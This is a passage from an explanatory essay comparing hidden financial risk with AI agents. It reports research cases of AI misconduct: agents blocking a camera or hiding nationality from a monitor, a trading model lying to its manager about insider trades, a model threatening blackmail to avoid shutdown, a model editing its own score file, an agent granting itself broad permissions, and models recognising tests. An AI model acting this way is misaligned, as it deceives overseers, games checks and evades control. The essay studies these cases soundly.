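The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is unlikely if the firm keeps changing the model behind its agent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists three Anthropic releases in about five months: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A firm that switched each time would have had only a short record of each model.

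But AI has an advantage over fund managers here, because a firm can copy an agent. If 149 copies each run a plant for one quarter, they complete as many quarters of operation as one agent running one plant would in about 37 years. If each plant has a 2% risk of a stoppage in that quarter, the firm should expect about three stoppages and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

This works only if the plants fail independently. If all the copies relied on the same supplier, one fire there would stop every plant, and the quarter would provide one observation instead of 149. The risk must also be as high in the first quarter as it is later. An agent that stops servicing machines may do no visible harm for two years, so all 149 copies would have clean records after a quarter. Similarly, 149 loan officers working for one quarter each would see none of the defaults that occur in year three.

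Copies therefore help with rare losses but do little about slow ones. A simulation can help with both if it includes the event that causes the loss.

### Holding pay back and taking it back

Finance has tried to deal with slow losses by changing when people get paid. Under deferral, an employer holds back part of a bonus for several years. Under a clawback, it takes back pay when later losses show the pay was unearned. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, note that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, adopted principles on pay in 2009, after the financial crisis.

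Contracts without these features can cost investors a lot. If a hedge fund gains $100 million one year and loses it the next, it has earned nothing overall, but a manager on a 20% bonus keeps $20 million. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, by Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, found that the effective bonus rate across hedge funds was about 50% over 22 years, although contracts set an average of about 20%. Investors kept 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above a risk-free return. The researchers blamed the one-sided contract, investors who chased past returns, and the closure of funds that had fallen below their earlier peaks.

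British regulators recently cut the time senior bankers wait for their full bonus from eight years to four, and allowed them to receive part of it from the first year instead of the third, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The regulators had first proposed five years for certain senior managers but went further after hearing from the industry, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025). The period for clawing back pay is still five years, or seven for senior managers, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers bonuses the final rules*.

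Four years is long enough to catch the invented loans that default in year three, but often too short to catch a rare loss. A strategy with a 2% risk of such a loss each quarter has a 72% chance of avoiding one for four years and a 57% chance of avoiding one for seven.

Delaying pay for longer can also do harm. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model of bank pay, moderate deferral reliably increases managers' effort to control risk only if the managers have good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how information about their work arrives over time. Strict deferral requirements always backfire in the model. One likely reason is that an impatient manager values a bonus less if it is many years away, so the bank has to pay more for the same effort and may accept less effort instead.

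Foster and Young tested deferral on their example of a $100 million fund, in which an unskilled manager fakes an extra 10% return a year. This time the manager receives the whole performance bonus after ten years. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving that long, and the bonus is then $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus in their 2008 draft, but the manager collects it only if the fund survives. Allowing for the chance of a crash, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, and the manager also collects yearly management fees. That is still a strong temptation for someone who adds nothing on average.

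Penalties fail for a more surprising reason. Suppose a manager must set aside $10 million, which investors take if the fund collapses.

- **The skilled manager** could have invested the $10 million privately and, at 10% a year above the safe return, made an extra $15.9 million over ten years. The fee must therefore be more than $15.9 million, or the manager will refuse the job.
- **The mimic** has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the $10 million. The gamble pays on average if 0.386 × fee is more than $6.14 million, which again means a fee above $15.9 million.

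All these sums leave out what the safe bond would have earned. The two thresholds are equal for any size of penalty, so a penalty large enough to keep out mimics who care only about average earnings also keeps out skilled managers. Foster and Young therefore wanted skilled managers to disclose more, including information about risks that investors can verify.

This argument about penalties doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent can't turn down the job, so a large penalty doesn't drive away good agents. But an agent learns from the penalty only if the loss occurs, in reality or in a simulation.

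### A pay date that depends on the record

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, propose a contract in which the pay date can move. In their model, nobody knows at first how skilled a manager is. Investors learn about the manager's skill from the returns and move their money accordingly, while the manager can secretly take gambles that earn nothing on average. In a simplified version, the manager's best gamble is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise so that investors can't identify the trade.

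Managers are more tempted to gamble when they are impatient, or when a good reputation would bring them much more money to manage. The temptation is also greater in fields where skill earns a high profit for the risk taken, because good returns there do more to convince investors. The model predicts that "fallen stars", managers who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

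The proposed contract changes payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. It also adjusts the promised pay so that it never falls below what the manager could get elsewhere. Otherwise, the manager could threaten to leave and demand new terms. The contract removes the incentive to gamble because a gamble improves a manager's reputation only until their true skill becomes clear.

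It may take decades to tell a mimic from a skilled manager. In Foster and Young's example, the chance that a mimic still matches a skilled manager's record falls from 39% after ten years to 15% after 20 and 6% after 30. Their mimic also has a reason to wait, since the fund keeps growing as long as it survives. In Makarov and Plantin's model, by contrast, skill earns less as a fund gets larger. The two papers disagree about how much patience helps partly because they assume different things about growth.

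A firm could use an AI agent's record to decide when to give it more authority. The firm would have one advantage over an investor, whose manager could leave for a better offer, because an agent has no such offer. But the firm would still have to wait for the risk to show up in the record.

### Bringing late losses into training

An AI agent has no bonus to defer, but a developer can change which losses count in training, most simply by making training episodes longer. For this to work, the loss has to fall inside the episode, and the discount factor γ has to be close enough to 1 for the loss to matter. Training must also connect the loss to the decision that caused it, which gets harder when thousands of other decisions come in between. Outside a simulation, the developer would also have to wait three years for the full results of a three-year episode.

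Longer episodes can also teach an agent to tamper with later measurements, so they help only when tampering is hard. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple grid world in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block falls in. The agent can instead push one block in front of the camera and then collect a reward for each block it pushes into the hole. The agent did the job as intended when it was trained to look only one step ahead, but it learned to block the camera when it was trained to look further.

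Another method is to penalize the system once a loss is discovered. When a loan defaults, a bank could mark the decision to lend as a bad one and train its lending system on the corrected record. This requires good records and an unmistakable loss, and loan defaults usually provide both. The system must also still be learning. If the bank has since replaced the model, the penalty can improve only the replacement.

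Developers also retrain models after incidents. Farquhar and colleagues call this "patching" and point out that it works only when someone can detect the bad behaviour. They describe a hypothetical agent, trained to make a profit, that discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer then penalises the agent in training for setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. A simpler problem with rare losses is that the first incident may be the disaster the firm wanted to avoid.

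### Approving a step before its results are known

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, avoids waiting for the loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what each action tries to maximise:

- **Ordinary training:** reward now + expected future rewards
- **MONA:** reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly sets up a later trick.

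In one experiment on loan decisions, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same income left "very little disposable income." The model trained with MONA received the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the final decision didn't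 affect how it learned to write the summary. It scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions stayed the same when the nationality was changed.

The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before training. So the experiment is good evidence that a late reward can teach a model to encode information secretly, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused it to do so.

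MONA depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the hidden signals came back when the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used that decision's score as the approval. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible before its results are known, whereas a clawback is based on those results.

In the purchasing example, the agent would propose to stop ordering from a backup supplier. An overseer who knows why the firm pays for backups would give the step a low score without waiting for a factory to stop. That score must be low enough to outweigh the immediate saving. If the overseer also considers only the bill, the agent gets approval in a single step and MONA can't help, because it protects against tricks that need several steps. A developer therefore has to make each step small enough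 for someone to judge.

Training with MONA may also reduce a system's performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first. Their language-model tests had only two steps, so they show little about how the method would work over a year of purchasing.

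### AI-written code and its later costs

Software is one of the few kinds of AI work where researchers can already look for delayed losses, because a project's history records each change and whether someone later undid it. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into the company's code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

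Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share labelled as AI-authored went from almost nothing to about 90%. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature.

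These results count against a sudden rise in obvious failures, since a common, fast-acting fault would probably have shown up among so many changes. But the follow-up was too short to detect slow losses. AI-authored changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data ended the following April, so much of the AI-written code was only a few months old. Suppose a type of flaw takes a year on average to surface, with the same chance of surfacing at any time. A 14-day check would catch about 4% of such flaws, and five months of observation about 34%.

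After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's fault-tracking system. They also warned that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and that their measures miss incidents and maintainability. They concluded that they could not rule out harm to quality.

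He and colleagues review earlier research with mixed results. In one study, He and a different group of colleagues found that open-source projects using Cursor, an AI coding tool, gained speed in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. Liu and colleagues reported that AI-generated code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrite code from AI agents more often. But Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers built on code that others had written with AI help, and found it no harder to maintain. Of these findings, added complexity is the closest to a delayed loss, because it may not cause a team problems until someone has to change the code.

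Meanwhile, people are checking less of the code before the delay begins. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. At these organisations, people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review changes with traceable AI use than other changes. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Comments fell in both groups, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation.

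A better test would match AI-written and human-written changes merged in the same month by size and purpose, then follow both groups for several years. Researchers would count outages, security flaws and hours of repair work, including those that came after the original authors had moved on. For code merged in April 2026, three years of follow-up would end in April 2029.

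## Judging results without seeing how they were produced

Following AI-written code for three years would show how often it fails, but someone could also read the code now. Foster and Young similarly wanted hedge fund managers to disclose more about what they do, because returns alone can't separate skill from hidden risk. Without this disclosure, they warned, investors might lose confidence and withdraw, putting good managers out of business along with bad ones.

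An investor who knows a fund's positions, meaning everything it owns and owes, can estimate a loss before it happens. Anyone with standard pricing software and a list of the options LJM had sold could have estimated what a crash would do to the fund, as LJM did in an internal report.

An AI agent that runs part of a business also has positions, including the contracts it has signed, the stock it holds, the insurance it has cancelled and the access it has given to other software. An inspector can list these and estimate what a fire would cost. But positions show only today's exposure, so the inspector also needs to know the agent's policy, meaning what it would do if prices, suppliers or instructions changed. Much of a fund manager's policy is in his or her head, whereas an AI agent's is in a model that its developer can copy and run, although nobody can simply read it.

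### Secret, unreadable and misreported methods

Disclosing a holding can make it less profitable, so hedge funds sometimes have a good reason to keep their positions secret, and secrecy alone reveals little about skill. In a model by Gervais and Strobl (2013), the most and least skilled managers both choose opaque funds, while managers of middling skill choose transparent ones. The best managers save the cost of monitoring because they expect their results to distinguish them eventually, and the worst hope to be mistaken for the best. In this model, an investor who rejected every opaque fund would avoid the worst managers but also miss the best.

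AI developers also withhold information. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo could read Astra's written reasoning for two days but could not read that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for one comparison. A firm that rents an agent may see even less, depending on what the seller shows.

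Even a fully disclosed method can be too complex to check. Foster and Young credit Andrew Lo, a finance researcher, with showing how a fund can use synthetic options to hide that it is selling crash insurance. A manager can create a synthetic option by trading ordinary shares, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. This earns small gains while prices fluctuate slightly, but in a crash the fund keeps buying all the way down. An investor who looked at the holdings on a calm day would see only shares and cash, because the risk comes from the trading rule. The AI equivalent is a model that anyone can download. Its billions of parameters are public, but nobody can tell from them how it would respond to a supplier's bankruptcy.

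Whoever runs a strategy can also misreport it. The SEC alleges that LJM did this when it told investors how much they could lose in a day. AI models have misreported trades in experiments.

### An AI trader that misled its manager

Scheurer and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, then a leading model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the design. GPT-4 played an investment manager at an invented firm and was under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and reported the trade to a fictional manager without mentioning the tip. The instructions didn't tell it to lie. How often it made the trade depended substantially on whether the instructions encouraged profit or discouraged such behaviour.

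*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger version with seven openly available models, all much less capable than the leading ones. In each run, the model saw a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and a private message about a coming merger. It decided whether to trade and explained its decision to the manager, who then asked directly whether it had known about the merger. The researchers tried instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless and five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. Another AI model judged the answers.

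Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and kept up a false account under questioning in 31.0%. Teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, one recommended a trade and one decided, did so in 68.2% and 62.2% of runs, so the added agents didn't act as a check. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams kept up the deception in 87% of runs. Teams deceived the manager more often than single agents mainly because they made the trade more often. In runs where they made the trade, single agents kept up the false account about 88% of the time and teams about 91%.

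Onyame and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. The share of team runs with an insider trade fell from 68% to 37%, and the share with a sustained false account fell from 62% to 30%. Another method worked much better in some conditions.

Shkolnikov questions whether such results show an intention to deceive. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny having done so, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone.

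Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured admitting or denying the tip before it answered. Both favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip and could be misled, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Gemma's difference also depended heavily on the wording of the question, at 59 points for positive framing and 8 for negative. Giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than telling them how to do it. Shkolnikov concludes that a model can respond to whether a lie would work without having a deceptive aim of its own.

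An investor who relies on the false report loses the same amount whether the deception comes from the model's role and instructions or from a lasting aim to deceive. The cause matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. Changing the role and instructions may stop the deception in the first case, but a lasting aim could also affect the model's work in other jobs.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the trading test on the leading models of late 2026. Apollo's tests of Astra come closest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Apollo had doubts about what these much lower rates mean.

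### Inspecting an agent more closely than a trader

A bank that suspects a trader can read the trader's emails and ask questions, but it can't repeat a past day with one fact changed. A developer can come close to doing this with an AI agent.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models and restored each to the point just before the model's final turn. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol then each took over, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

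One of Astra's flagged runs looks a lot like hidden tail risk. A user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing software tests and merge the repairs under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the user's chat, code and task systems, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and scheduled it to run. The helper might have worked well for months, and someone judging it by the number of repaired tests would have seen nothing wrong, even though the danger was visible in its settings on the first day. Nothing in the case shows that Astra chose those settings because they would score well.

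Inspectors can also change an AI's instructions and rerun the same task to see how its behavior changes. A bank can't do this with a trader, who would remember the earlier attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly.

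Many AI models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tested monitoring models that were given only this reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Monitors given the reasoning were substantially better at working out what a model had done and why than monitors given only its actions. Reasoning helps most when the actions are ambiguous. For example, a model that fails a test may lack the ability or may be failing on purpose, and its answers could look the same either way.

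### Shorter reasoning and recognisable tests

This advantage shrank in 2026. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When both models wrote at similar length, the gap mostly closed, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, information added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but the justification in its written reasoning seemed unrelated to that information.

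OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI was still "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

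Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's. This helps somewhat in finding hidden financial risk, because cancelling an insurance policy shows up in the agent's actions whatever it writes beforehand. But shorter reasoning makes it harder to learn why the agent cancelled the policy and whether it would do the same elsewhere.

Models also often recognise tests. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because of this, and because Apollo had only three days, it didn't regard Astra's low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence of good or bad alignment. Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem, since OpenAI warns that thoughts about how people grade or oversee the model may stop appearing there.

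Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Normally, the model never attempted blackmail. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it threatened blackmail in some runs. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have contributed to the model's good behaviour, although suppressing those patterns could also have affected it in other ways.

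Replaying real work makes a test harder to recognise. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays.

### Looking inside the model

The Claude experiment used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds an internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. It starts from this average:

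J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the model's internal state at position t in a text, partway through its processing, and h_final(t′) is the state from which it produces its output, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(t) would alter h_final(t′). The researchers averaged this derivative over many positions in 1,000 texts to get J. Multiplying a new internal state by J, then turning the result into word scores in the model's usual way, gives a ranked list of words that the state makes more likely.

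Some of these words never appear in the output. When Claude completes a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" appears on the list although the model writes only "8". If researchers replace the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer becomes "6", which shows that the pattern helps produce the answer.

The technique has also exposed misconduct. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared on the list. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions. But the pattern might also activate because the model recognises that the edit is manipulative, as a reader of the file would. Changing the pattern and checking whether the model still edits the file would help to show whether the pattern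 causes the edit. Even if it does, as Shkolnikov argues, the aim could have come from the prompt or the training data.

Gurnee and colleagues say their technique captures this part of the model's processing only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, so it could miss a two-word concept such as "backup supplier". The patterns also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of what the model does without deliberate reasoning bypasses them.

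In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deception directly by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The best classifiers distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy, while those for the smallest models did no better than chance.

Even 90% accuracy is too low if deception is rare. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 reports, of which 10 are deceptive, and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It would flag 9 deceptive reports and 999 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged reports would be deceptive. The classifier could still help an inspector decide which reports to read first.

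Such a tool can also detect something other than what its users think. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied internal features that an automated system had labelled as related to deception. Most stayed inactive when models lied in a game, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lies. In another test, with 149 insider-trading prompts, the pattern of internal activity distinguished runs in which a model traded from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which concern trading rather than honesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

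Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of the risk examined here, because an AI can create risk without any bad intentions. The purchasing agent, for example, may drop its backup suppliers because they cost more, with no internal activity about fires or about misleading the finance director.

### Reading the supplier list

The purchasing agent's risk is much easier to find in its positions. An inspector sorts the supplier list by part and sees that many parts have one supplier, down from two last year. The inspector then asks what a fire at one of those suppliers would cost the firm. These first steps could take a few minutes.

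Records of fires and bankruptcies at similar suppliers could help answer the remaining question of whether a stoppage is likely enough to outweigh the saving. Someone who saw only the purchasing bill might wait decades for an answer and never learn why the bill fell.

The inspector needed the right document. A log of every order would have been less useful, because it shows the orders the agent placed and not those it stopped placing. The inspector also had last year's list for comparison and knew why a firm might pay for two suppliers. Small changes to the example make the risk much harder to see:

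- **A shared source.** Every part has two suppliers, but both buy the same chemical from one plant. The supplier list looks safe because the risk lies outside the firm's records.
- **Many small changes.** The agent persuades 200 suppliers to accept payment a little later. No single contract looks dangerous, but several suppliers now have less cash to survive a recession.
- **A dangerous rule.** The agent keeps the backups but would cancel them if the firm ran short of cash, which may happen in the same recession that bankrupts suppliers. The list is safe on the day of the inspection, just as a fund with synthetic options appears to hold only shares and cash.

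An inspector who thinks to simulate a cash shortage can expose the dangerous rule by rerunning the agent. To find the shared source, the inspector needs information from the suppliers, and to find the many small changes, the inspector has to add them up across 200 contracts. An AI model could add them up if someone asked it to look for weaker suppliers.

Nobody seems to have measured how many real AI-run strategies are as easy to read as the original supplier list. As partial evidence, OpenAI found that a monitor can often catch highly destructive behaviour from the actions alone, but that subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. Dropping a second supplier looks like neither destruction nor a mistake, since good managers do it too when the backup isn't worth its price. An inspector would have to judge whether the saving justified the risk, which takes knowledge of the business as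 well as access to the agent.

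## Evaluators who depend on what they evaluate

An inspector who knows the business and has full access to the AI agent may still approve it if a harsh verdict would cost the inspector money. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that told investors how safe the bonds were.

### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

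*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the market for credit ratings. In the model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer, the company selling the bonds, agrees to publish the rating. An issuer that dislikes a rating can try another agency. Some investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's pensions and their own pay hardly depends on how the bonds perform.

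Half of the investments in the model are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability p. An agency's analysis identifies the type correctly with probability e, which lies between 1/2 and 1. If the analysis says an investment is bad, the issuer won't pay for a bad rating, so the agency must either lose the fee or publish a good rating it doesn't believe. A default would then damage its reputation, at a cost R. In simplified form, the agency gains from inflating the rating if:

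fee > e × p × R

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the analysis is right 80% of the time, and a default would cost the agency $10 million in lost trust. If bad investments default 25% of the time, inflating a rating costs the agency 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million = $2 million on average, which is more than the fee, so the agency is better off being honest. In a boom, bad investments might default only 10% of the time. The expected cost then falls to $0.8 million, which is less than the fee, so the agency gains by inflating the rating even though it is no less scrupulous than before. Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers who bring them a lot of business.

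Shopping for ratings misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose an honest agency mistakes a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time. If three such agencies err independently, the issuer of a bad investment has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting at least one good rating to publish. Bolton and colleagues cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which agencies always tell the truth, and noisier ratings give issuers more scope to shop. Competition can therefore make matters worse, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, even though two ratings contain more information than one.

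The two faults need different remedies. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main agencies agreed that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but does nothing about shopping. Stopping that also requires agencies to disclose every rating an issuer asks for. But an agency paid upfront may put less work into its analysis, so Bolton and colleagues thought that someone might need to oversee the agencies' methods.

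### The ratings of mortgage-related securities

Many of the ratings that failed in 2008 were on collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, often tied to mortgages, that its designers divide into slices called tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the top one last, so the top tranche can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans are risky. The designers want this tranche to be as large as possible.

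In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs using data from a major rating agency. They compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's model supported with the size that actually received the rating. In their 2009 working paper, 84% of the differences favoured the issuer, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share of the CDO.

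The agency raised the AAA share most for CDOs where the model supported the smallest share. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the model supported 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. For the fifth with the largest, the model supported 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. Neither the manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the agency's analysts don't seem to have been correcting errors in the model.

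The agency also departed from its published standards. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only its default-risk limit for AA, the next rating down. Allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, several steps lower.

The data fit what the model predicts if the agency had much to gain from pleasing issuers, but none of this proves that anyone sold a rating. The agencies denied misconduct, and the working paper notes that an SEC review of more than two million emails had turned up only a few embarrassing ones. There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. A single rating may be the one the issuer kept after discarding others, although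 Benmelech and Dlugosz call their evidence only suggestive.

CDO designers could also use the agency's rating software free of charge, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for it. They could change the loans and the sizes of the tranches until the top tranche only just passed. Every rating model underestimates some risks, and a search for the cheapest design that passes will tend to find those risks, even when the agency is honest.

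### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat of what happens when an auditor no longer depends on the firm it audits. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the state regulator.

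The regulator already certified auditors, could strike off those who filed false reports, and didn't let an audit firm inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

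- **Choice.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

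The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories still under the old system to measure how honest the auditors there had been. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the limit on airborne particles, and most of their readings fell just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limits about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The changes cut this gap by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the auditors' circumstances and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the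 engineers'.

About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories with the new audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's water or electricity, for extreme cases. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

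The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the others depend on one another. A higher fee does little if a factory can still pay the auditor on the side, and random checks do little if auditors can still win customers with a reputation for leniency.

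### AI testers who need the developer's permission

AI evaluations can go wrong in similar ways. The evaluator may depend on the developer for money or access, or the developer may run many tests and publish only the favorable results. An AI system can also learn what its evaluator accepts, even if the evaluator is independent and the developer publishes every result.

It is easy to find AI evaluators who depend on developers for access. OpenAI approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. These cases show that the developer controls how long an outside tester can look and how much it sees, as the Gujarat factories controlled who did their next audit. They don't show that this dependence led to favorable verdicts, since METR's report was hardly flattering.

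Firms that use AI agents are in a better position than investors who relied on ratings. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent loses money if production stops, so it wants an accurate evaluation and can pay for one itself. Its position worsens if the agent's seller also supplies the monitoring software, because the seller then has a reason to set the software to raise few alarms, particularly if the customer judges the agent by the number of alarms.

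### Publishing the best of many tests

AI developers can shop for scores much as issuers shopped for ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

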